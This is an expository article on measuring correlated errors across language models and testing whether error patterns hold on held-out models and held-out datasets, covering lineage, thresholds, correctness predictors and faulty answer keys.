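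Models from different developers can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Newer models from different developers also make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With three Gemini models added, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

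Agreement above the random baseline does not prove common ancestry. If one wrong option looks far more plausible than the rest, models with nothing in common will also choose it. The random baseline does not account for this, as Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge.

### How often two models fail together

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates two models' joint failures into those expected from their error rates alone and those that come from correlation. It studies false claims that both models accept as true, but its formula works for any kind of failure.

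Let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model fails an item and 0 otherwise, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models fail, so its average is the joint error rate, which Gorbett and colleagues call false agreement (FA). The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

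$$\operatorname{Cov}(E_1,E_2) = \text{FA} - p_1p_2.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In their example, two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, so on 1,000 questions they would fail 100 and 50. If the failures are independent, the models share about five of them, or 0.5% of the questions. They can share at most 50, or 5%, which happens when the weaker model fails every question the better one fails. Even then the correlation is only 0.69, because the weaker model also fails 50 questions that the better one gets right. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 25 shared failures, five times as many as independence would.

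Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), using five datasets of true and false claims. To compare families, they used two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is a logistic regression fitted to the same activations.

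| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Joint error, same family | Joint error, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the joint error. By the formula, if both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation by 0.10 removes only 1.6 percentage points of joint error ($0.10 \times 0.16$), and pairing with a slightly less accurate model can cancel that reduction. Two of the five families had only one model each. Both models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the mass-mean correlations were 0.36 and 0.30. When Gorbett and colleagues also matched the models by size, few comparisons remained and the difference was no longer statistically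 significant. Joint error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor predictor of any particular pair's joint error.

A detector trained on both models' activations ranked the claims that both had accepted by how likely each was to be false, as a test of whether shared errors have recognisable signs. With mass-mean probes, its average AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset. When it was trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, AUROC fell to 0.64, so it kept about 44% of its advantage over guessing. With logistic probes, AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.66. A detector that read only one model's activations did as well as one that read both, so the signs were mostly those of a single model being wrong.

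### The effective number of models

The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. If $n$ models' results each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

An average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent models would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

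$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

the same formula as for repeated runs of one question. Ten models with a correlation of 0.4 are worth $10/4.6 \approx 2.2$ independent ones. A hundred such models are worth about 2.5, and no number of them can exceed $1/\rho = 2.5$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 language-inference items, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority label from 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Changing the prompt wording or label order made almost no difference.

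Taking one model from each family did not make the tests more independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of models fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail the same items.

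Hossain and colleagues got better results by mixing models of different ability. Their six leading models counted as 1.9 independent models, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. Part of the gain could come from the difference in error rates alone, since the errors of two models with very different error rates can't correlate near 1. But at the two groups' average error rates of about 11% and 34%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.49, and the actual correlation was only 0.07.

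Treating correlated answers as independent can make a weak result look significant. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 items, each with votes from ten judges (five open models, each with two prompts). The preference for the better replies was significant in 79% of samples when the test counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in 52% when it counted each item once.

The correlation between models' failures on individual questions is only a rough guide to how many independent models support an error pattern, because two models can inherit the same 20-point negation gap from a parent and still fail mostly different negated questions. The researcher needs the correlation between the models' gaps. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 8 points between families and 6 points between models within a family. Two models from one family then have gaps with a correlation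 of $64/(64+36) = 0.64$, and four of them count as only $4/2.92 \approx 1.4$ independent models. Estimating these two standard deviations requires several families with several models each.

An average correlation also can't show how often every model fails the same question. For example, three models could each fail half the questions in two benchmarks. In the first, all three models answer one quarter of the questions correctly, and a different pair of models fails each of the other three quarters. In the second, each model alone fails a different quarter, and all three fail the remaining quarter. Every pair has a correlation of zero in both benchmarks, but all three models fail together on 0% of the questions in the first and 25% in the second.

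In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Although the observed figure rests on only 17 problems, a researcher who wants to claim that every model fails a certain kind of question should count the joint failures directly rather than infer them from pairwise correlations.

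### A common weakness or a common inheritance

Highly correlated errors can have two explanations, and whether a new model is likely to share the errors depends on which is right. Suppose ten models all do badly on negated questions. Negation may be hard to learn from text, and then the next model will probably struggle too unless its developer addresses the problem. Or the ten models may have learned from the same flawed data or the same teacher model, and a model without that influence may handle negation well. Someone choosing among the ten doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because in either case asking a second one would give little protection against these errors.

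Adjusting for difficulty doesn't reliably separate the two readings, because it can hide an inherited error. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty, which also allows for tempting wrong answers. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the sample fails a question, the method can't distinguish a hard question from a shared blind spot. When they included only OpenAI models, those models appeared almost unrelated, and the correlation emerged as they added models from other developers.

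Jo and colleagues found more direct signs of inheritance among models on Hugging Face. The models formed two clusters that seemed to match contributors and model families, but did not match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

An outside measure of difficulty avoids the circularity, and Kohli used disagreement among the human labellers. The nine models' majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent, and human disagreement explained only 6.8% of this shortfall. But questions can be hard for models without dividing people, so difficulty could still explain some of the rest.

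Family resemblance can also be absent where errors are highly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Models from one family were not noticeably more alike than others. This counts against family-specific inheritance, but similar training text could still explain it, as could the way the questions were written. (Removing suspected errors in the answer key changed the shared error by only about 5%.)

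To test whether an error pattern is inherited, a researcher can compare the suspected parent's descendants with equally able models that have a different parent. If the pattern appears only in the descendants, inheritance is the better explanation. If it appears in both groups, a common weakness becomes more likely, although both groups may still have learned from the same web text. An inherited error can last a long time if developers keep training new models on old models' outputs.

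### Choosing target models by ancestry

The researcher should record each candidate model's developer, parent model and any known teacher, then group related candidates into lineages. Holding out a whole family keeps the target's relatives out of the search for the pattern, but the targets can still be related to each other. Suppose there are ten targets: four models derived from Llama, three Qwen models and one model from each of three other developers. If the pattern holds for only the Llama and Qwen models, it holds for seven of the ten models but only two of the five lineages.

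If the pattern holds for all ten models and they come from five lineages, the researcher can average the gaps within each lineage and run a sign test on the five averages. This gives a probability of $1/2^5 \approx 0.03$, compared with about 0.001 if the ten models are counted separately. Even 0.03 is optimistic, because lineages can share training text and therefore errors.

Near-copies of a target model add little independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge raised the effective number of judges by 0.11. A second version can still help check whether a result is stable, but it should not count as another lineage.

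Developers often keep a model's ancestry secret, but its outputs contain clues. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method from genetics, treating a piece of text as a gene and the possible next tokens as variants of that gene. It then builds a family tree from how often each model produces each variant. The tree recovered known relationships among open models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' replies together. Similar replies compress better as a pair because the program can reuse what they share. They corrected for length and the mix of characters by repeating the measurement on shuffled replies. They used 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts to predict which pairs would choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.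 Pairs whose replies differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest (−0.22), so the measure can help in choosing between candidate models but isn't enough to establish that two models are independent.

Measuring error correlation directly is better when there are enough labelled questions, but these should be separate from the questions that will test the pattern. The pattern is less likely to hold if a researcher picks target models because they fail different test questions from the source model, and more likely to hold if the researcher picks them because they fail the same ones.

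Ability also needs to vary separately from lineage. If the only unrelated target model is also much stronger than the source model, a pattern that disappears in it could have depended on either lineage or ability. A better set includes models from at least two lineages at the source model's level of ability and, where possible, stronger and weaker models from each.

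## Holding out datasets

A pattern that holds for unrelated models may still be an artefact of the questions they all answered. On a held-out dataset, for example, the error detector that Gorbett and colleagues built kept less than half of its advantage over guessing. To claim that a pattern is general, researchers therefore have to hold out whole datasets as well as models.

### Leave-one-dataset-out, step by step

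The procedure needs several datasets to which the same definition of the pattern applies. The same model should answer all of them under the same grading rule, so that only the dataset changes.

1. Group related datasets. Datasets belong together if they share writers, a question template, source texts, or a program that generated the questions. From here on, each group counts as one dataset.
2. Remove duplicates. If a question appears in two groups, exactly or in slightly different words, drop it from the sources whenever the other copy is in the target.
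3. Set one group aside and find the pattern in the others. Every choice that depends on data belongs in this step, including the wording of the definition, the settings of any clustering method and the cut-off for "risky".
4. Apply the pattern, unchanged, to the group set aside and score it.
5. Repeat the last two steps with each group as the target.
6. Report the score for each group, then the average.

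If $P_{-i}$ is the pattern found without dataset $D_i$, the score for that dataset is

$$S_i = \text{score}(P_{-i}, D_i).$$

Skipping the grouping step can invalidate the test, because the held-out dataset may share errors with the dataset where the pattern was found. In the negation example, the writer who lost track of the "not" might also have sold questions to a second benchmark, using the same template and making the same mistakes in the answer key. A researcher who treated the two benchmarks as separate would then find an apparent weakness in one and mistakenly confirm it in the other.

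As with leave-one-model-out, the average score measures how well the method of finding patterns works. A pattern that the researcher wrote down after reading all the datasets therefore still needs to be tested on a dataset from outside the collection.

The last step is to score each dataset separately, because pooling the predictions can give a meaningless result. Suppose three datasets have 100 questions each, and the model fails 10 questions in the first, 20 in the second and 60 in the third. A useless predictor gives every question in the held-out dataset the average failure rate of the other two. The predicted risk is 40% for the first dataset, 35% for the second and 15% for the third. Within each dataset the AUROC is 0.5, since all the questions tie. Over all 300 questions it is 0.24, much worse than guessing, because the hardest dataset gets the lowest predicted risk when the predictor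 learns only from the two easier ones.

### Classifiers that learn to recognise a dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how far ordinary tests can overstate the performance of a classifier that has learned dataset clues. The classifiers had to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using a language model's internal activations as it read each prompt. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC depended heavily on the test:

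- 0.996 in cross-validation, which splits the combined prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn
- 0.997 on the ordinary test splits that six of the datasets provide
- 0.912 on whole datasets that the classifier had not seen.

The chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a benign one was 0.4% in cross-validation and 8.8% on unseen datasets, about 22 times as high. Across four language models, performance fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points from cross-validation to unseen datasets.

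The classifier could often get the answer right just by recognising the dataset, since six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. The datasets were also easy to tell apart. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But accuracy also fell on unseen datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. On five of these, it averaged 12.5 points lower than in cross-validation. The drop varied widely between datasets, from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another.

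Fomin does not claim that the clues cause the drop. Deleting 14 features that looked like dataset clues hardly changed the results, perhaps because other features carried the same information.

The study also shows why related datasets should be held out together. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical instructions, but kept AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, separate. The classifier was right on 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin held the two out one at a time, but on only 44.6% with both held out. Training on one had evidently helped the classifier with the other, although they have different names and publishers. For the other kinds of prompt, holding out the whole category changed accuracy by at most about four percentage points.

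Duplicates mattered less. Exact copies of 10.5% of the prompts appeared in another dataset, but all were benign prompts shared between benign datasets. Fomin expects that removing them would, if anything, widen the gap.

For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer to read by comparing scores on the held-out datasets. This probably made the reported gap too small for those models, because the datasets meant to test the classifier also influenced one of its settings.

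Leaving out datasets can also reveal whether one of them supplies most of a pattern. Fomin compares the weight of each feature in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset is missing, and keeps the lowest ratio. The same calculation works for an error pattern. If $g$ is the average gap in error rates over all datasets and $g^{(-i)}$ is the average without dataset $i$, the share that survives the worst omission is

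$$r = \min_i \frac{g^{(-i)}}{g}.$$

Suppose five datasets of equal size show gaps of 2, 3, 1, 4 and 40 points. The average gap is 10 points, mostly because of the fifth dataset. Without that dataset the average is 2.5 points, so $r$ is 2.5/10, or 0.25. In Fomin's classifier, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features had an $r$ below 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3 the count is 7, and with 0.7 it is 28.

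### Keeping the threshold or resetting it

A yes/no pattern such as "contains a negation" needs no threshold, but a graded one does. Suppose a model often fails questions longer than 300 words, and the longest question in the target dataset has 250. With the original threshold, the pattern flags nothing. If the researcher looks at the failures and then lowers the threshold to 150 words, the pattern may work well, but the claim has changed from "fails long questions" to "fails questions that are long for their dataset".

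David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) argue for keeping the threshold in *Latent Undertow*, a study of how typing errors affect classifiers like those above. They held out 29 datasets in turn and flagged a prompt whenever its score exceeded 0.5. This measures how a classifier would perform if its developer released it with no labelled examples from the new setting. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset would also test how well someone had recalibrated the classifier.

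Keeping the threshold fixed revealed failures that choosing a new one would have hidden. Five classifier designs correctly classified 77.5% to 82.1% of prompts in unseen datasets, compared with over 99% in cross-validation. On one dataset of harmless conversations, all five were right less than 3% of the time, meaning they flagged nearly everything.

But a fixed threshold can also make a useful ranking look useless. In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another, so any single value would have suited some of them badly. David and colleagues found a related problem when they pooled scores from different rounds. One design had an average AUROC of 0.844 within datasets but only 0.747 when they pooled the predictions. It ranked prompts fairly well inside each dataset, but the same score meant different things in different rounds. (Only seven of the 29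 datasets contained both kinds of prompt, which an AUROC requires.)

It makes sense to report an error pattern's result with the original threshold first, since a user without labelled answers would get that result. The researcher can then choose a new threshold on one part of the target dataset, test it on the rest, and report that result second. The second result supports the narrower claim that the pattern works once someone has checked some answers from the target dataset.

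A compromise is to flag a fixed share of the target dataset, such as the riskiest 10% of questions. This requires the new questions but no marked answers. However, it flags 10% of the questions even if the model answers them all correctly.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the same predictor on new models and new datasets. They collected eight models' answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and had another model grade each answer using the answer key. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate the chance that an answer was right from the question, the full response and the name of the model that gave it.

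The eight models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Xiao and colleagues trained the predictor on about 70% of the questions and tested it on others, so it could not score well by memorizing which questions the models had failed. For comparison, they trained separate predictors on the answers of a single model.

Accuracy here is the share of answers that the predictor correctly calls right or wrong. Besides accuracy and AUROC, Xiao and colleagues report the calibration error, which measures how far the predictor's stated probabilities are from the truth. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability and takes

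$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k \rvert,$$

where $n_k$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $k$, $\text{conf}_k$ is their average predicted probability and $\text{acc}_k$ is the share of those answers that were right. If a predictor gives 100 answers a 90% chance each and 80 are right, the gap for that bin is 0.10.

| Target | Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
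|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini on MMLU | Trained on this model | 78.7% | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| Phi-3-mini on MMLU | General, had not seen this model | 80.0% | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B on MMLU | Trained on this model | 87.3% | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B on MMLU | General, had not seen this model | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.877 |
| TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | General, trained only on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.105 | 0.896 |
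| TriviaQA | General, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.031 | 0.896 |

On two models excluded from its training, the general predictor did as well as or slightly better than a predictor trained specifically for each. Phi-3-mini is the more convincing case because Qwen3-32B has close relatives among the eight source models, and the predictor itself started from one of them. The general predictor was also trained on about eight times as many answers as each single-model predictor, which may account for some of its advantage.

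On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, the general predictor was slightly less accurate than the predictor trained on TriviaQA, and its calibration error was more than four times as large. Xiao and colleagues conclude that prediction carries over better between model families than between datasets. Their AUROCs support a narrower conclusion, because the general predictor ranked TriviaQA answers just as well as the predictor trained on them. Its scores just didn't match the actual rate of correct answers as closely. The study also tested only one change of dataset, and both datasets largely test factual knowledge.

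Recalibrating the predictor gave results consistent with this reading. Xiao and colleagues took 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 marked answers, and fitted a curve that converts the predictor's original scores into the success rates observed in that sample. Calibration error fell from 0.105 to 0.031 and accuracy rose to 84.4%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.896. The recalibration in effect reset the threshold and hardly changed the order of the answers. Because the curve was fitted to TriviaQA data, TriviaQA no longer counts as an entirely new dataset for the recalibrated predictor.

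It is less clear whether the predictor learned an error pattern. Because it reads the response, it can rely partly on its own ability to answer the question. Someone who knows the capital of Australia can mark "Sydney" wrong without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

Xiao and colleagues separated these abilities by hiding parts of the input. When the predictor was given only the question, training on eight models made it 2 percentage points more accurate than training on one. This suggests that some of the same questions were hard for several models, which is the kind of regularity an error pattern describes. Adding the chosen answer to the input raised accuracy by 7 points for the general predictor and 4 points for the single-model predictors. Xiao and colleagues attribute that larger gain to knowledge of the subject. The TriviaQA test used the version that is given the full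 input, so it can't show whether the question-only regularities hold on a new dataset.

Gemma-3-27B answers 78.8% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would be 78.8% accurate. The predictor trained on Gemma's own answers was 79.6% accurate, and the general one was 83.6% accurate.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) predicted the mistakes of three safety filters, which are models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. They held out each of 13 datasets in turn, using no marked examples from it. Their best fine-tuned predictor had an average AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the filter, so it could still rank the filters' decisions to some extent. Its calibration error was 0.21 to 0.23, which means its probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. The predictor was more accurate than a simple baseline, assuming that the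 filter was always right, on only seven to nine of the 13 datasets.

Faulkner and colleagues did better by giving GPT-5.4 ten marked examples and asking it to judge each decision. For the weakest filter, GPT-5.4 was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 58.2% for assuming the filter was always right. But GPT-5.4 can also decide for itself whether a prompt is harmful, so it may simply have been a better filter. Judging by their names, two of the 13 datasets, bipia and bipia_code, also seem to be related, and the researchers kept one among the sources when they tested on the other.

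### Describing what a question demands

A predictor that works by recognising datasets is of little use on a new dataset. An alternative is to rate every question on scales that mean the same thing in every dataset, and predict failure from those ratings. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They used 18 scales, 63 tasks and 15 models, as did a later version published in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

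Each scale has a rubric, a written guide defining levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with examples of each. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. Amount of work has its own scale because ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one but demand no more mathematical ability.

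A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For instance, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues added a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question can be easy to get right by luck.

For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to predict success from these 19 numbers. They compared it with two predictors that learned their own features from the question text. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows AUROC with calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 models with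 more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Test | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On new items from familiar tasks, the 19 demand levels and the fine-tuned predictor ranked failures equally well. On new benchmarks, the demand levels kept 73% of their advantage over guessing, the fine-tuned predictor kept 56%, and the embeddings kept none. Testing only on new items would have given no reason to prefer demand levels for ranking, apart from their needing less computation. Once the levels exist, training takes four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned predictor.

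This is likely because a predictor using learned features can succeed on new items by identifying which benchmark they come from. If a model fails 60% of a chemistry benchmark and 10% of a reading benchmark, a predictor that detects chemical formulas will rank many failures above successes, but that pattern gives no information about a law benchmark. A demand level means the same thing on all three, because the rubric does not mention any of them. Higher demands also generally make failure more likely, so a rule learned on one benchmark should usually point in the right direction on another. A predictor based on demand levels also has only 19 inputs, which leaves less room to fit accidental features of the source questions.

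Other explanations are possible. The demand levels may work partly as a good general estimate of how hard a question is, since the rubrics cover obvious sources of difficulty and a language model did the rating. When AUROC is computed over many benchmarks at once, a predictor also scores higher for ranking hard benchmarks above easy ones. Separate scores for each benchmark would show how well the demand levels predict failures within that benchmark. Pooling might also explain why the embedding predictor scored below 0.5 (0.398 for GPT-4o), as in the example of the three datasets.

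Even predictions based on demand levels were less accurate on new benchmarks, and the drop was larger for some models. The AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and contain too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. They expect wider coverage to make predictions as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but have not tested this. Some held-out benchmarks may also be less new than they seem. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA all test reasoning about time, so holding out one leaves two similar benchmarks among the sources.

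An error pattern should be described in terms that apply outside the dataset where it was found. "Fails the last section of this exam" applies only to that exam, but if the pattern is "fails questions that require keeping track of what three people each believe", a rater can identify the questions it covers in a new dataset before any model has answered them.

### Two datasets with the same flaw

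An error pattern may hold on a second dataset only because the two datasets have the same artefact. For example, the workers who wrote sentences for SNLI and MultiNLI tended to use negation for contradictions. A researcher who finds that models trained on either dataset misclassify true sentences containing "nobody" on SNLI would probably find the same on MultiNLI. The second result would look like independent support, but both results could come from the same way of collecting sentences.

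Štefánik and colleagues tested whether question-answering datasets share shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. They had proposed this overlap as one reason why some datasets fail to reveal shortcuts. They trained RoBERTa-Large separately on each of six datasets. They then divided the SQuAD questions into those that a given shortcut solves and those that it doesn't, and measured how much each model's accuracy dropped from the first group to the second.

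| Training dataset | Average drop in accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 3.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.2% |
| TriviaQA | 15.3% |
| SearchQA | 16.2% |

Four of the five other datasets produced a drop about as large as SQuAD's, or larger, in models trained on them, and the drop for TriviaQA and SearchQA was about five times as large. These models should not have learned the shortcuts if only SQuAD contained them, and Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain the same types of shortcut. The size of the drop is weaker evidence than its presence, because the questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder in other ways, which could make a model trained on a different dataset do worse on them.

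Someone who used NewsQA or NaturalQuestions as the target dataset to select the most robust of ten models could have picked one that depended on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the best choice.

A dataset that teaches shortcuts can still be useful for testing. TriviaQA was among the worst datasets for training but the best for revealing which models relied on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues looked at features such as size and format and found no clear explanation. They suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are poor tests partly because of their unusual formats, which may make the results depend on how well a model copes with the format. These results come from ten older models and five known shortcuts, so the ranking of datasets may not apply to current systems.

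A researcher can reduce the risk by listing whatever might have produced the pattern and checking each candidate dataset against the list. The list for the invented negation benchmark might look like this.

| Possible origin of the pattern | Source dataset | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | One contractor | Another contractor | Several teachers |
| Wording of negation | "Is it not true that ...?" | The same template | Many forms |
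| Answer format | Yes/no | Yes/no | Short written answer |
| Answer key | One person, unchecked | One person, unchecked | Two people, compared |

Candidate A has a new name and a new writer, but if the pattern held on it, three of the four explanations would still be open. Success on Candidate B would rule out far more. But if the pattern fails on B, the researcher won't know which of the four differences caused the failure. Candidate A is then useful because it changes only the writer.

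If only some of the target dataset's negated questions use the suspect template, another check is to compare their error rate with that of the other negated questions. Fomin also recommends training a classifier to tell the datasets apart. If it can't, they are probably too alike to serve as separate tests. A classifier that succeeds doesn't show that the tests are separate, because two datasets can look entirely different and still share a clue.

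### A new model on a new dataset

A pattern might hold for new models on the old dataset, and for the old models on a new dataset, but fail when both are new. A double hold-out tests for this. Suppose a researcher has six unrelated model lineages and five unrelated datasets, which makes 30 lineage-dataset pairs. Setting aside two lineages and two datasets divides the pairs into four blocks.

| | Three source datasets | Two target datasets |
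|---|---|---|
| **Four source lineages** | 12 pairs: find the pattern, then measure it on questions kept out of the search | 8 pairs: test the change of dataset |
| **Two target lineages** | 6 pairs: test the change of model | 4 pairs: test both changes together |

Only the 12 pairs in the first block may influence the pattern. The search therefore cannot use the target models' answers to the source datasets or the source models' answers to the target datasets. If the source models' answers to the target datasets were used even to reset a threshold, as in the repair with 5% of TriviaQA, those datasets would no longer be new.

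With so few lineages and datasets, one unusual choice of target could decide the result. The researcher can use the data more fully by making each of the 30 pairs the target in turn. Each round removes every pair with the target's lineage or dataset, which leaves 20 pairs, from five lineages and four datasets, for finding the pattern. The 30 results share much of their data, so the uncertainty still depends on having only six lineages and five datasets.

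The other blocks help to interpret the fourth. Suppose negation raises the error rate by 20 percentage points in the first block, by 17 for new models on the source datasets, and by 11 for the source models on new datasets. Changing the model has cost 3 points and changing the dataset 9. If these losses simply add up, the gap with both changes should be

$$17 + 11 - 20 = 8 \text{ points}.$$

A gap near 8 would mean the pattern is weaker but still present when both the model and the dataset are new. A gap near zero would mean the pattern appears only when at least one of them is familiar, which neither of the two simpler tests could have shown.

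None of these studies tested an error predictor on new models and new datasets together. Zhou and colleagues held out benchmarks, and Faulkner and colleagues held out datasets, but both trained a separate predictor for each system. Saban held out models but kept the same benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues came closest. They tested one predictor on MMLU answers from two new models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, and on answers to a new dataset, TriviaQA, from models seen in training. They would have covered the missing combination if the two new models had also answered TriviaQA.

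## Answer keys, graders and prompts that make errors look shared

A pattern can hold for new models on new datasets and still be an artefact if the same measurement fault affects them all. Models tested on a benchmark usually share the same prompt, reply length limit, grader and answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Leave-one-model-out testing will then confirm this apparent mistake each time, because the held-out model is graded against the same key.

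As in the negation example, errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If the key to a yes/no benchmark is wrong for 2% of the questions, those errors account for about 40% of the recorded failures of a model that actually gets 3% of questions wrong, and about 80% for a model that gets 0.5% wrong.

### Questions that every model fails

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions. On one of these they all chose the same option, and on six others 36 of them did. In all but one of these seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley calls such cases exceptional and says that the key is usually right. The seven were the most suspicious cases, so they don't show how many of the 160 had a faulty key.

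*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), a newer and larger study, found that none of the questions every model failed had a sound answer key. Land and Bikel collected answers to about 21,000 questions from 108 generative models. All 108 failed 27 questions, most of which asked which of two replies was better. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 by hand and judged that 22 were mislabelled and that neither reply was clearly better in the other five.

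Image recognition allows a more precise measurement, because people have relabelled all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard test set. Guo (2026) found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one family failed on, 61% had a wrong label. These figures imply that all 66 failed together on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

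Guo then fitted a curve that predicts the share of wrong labels from the share of images that every classifier in a group fails. The curve, fitted on one family of classifiers, predicted the results for two held-out families to within 2.4 percentage points on average. This would be an excellent result in an ordinary transfer test, but the pattern that transferred consisted of labelling mistakes.

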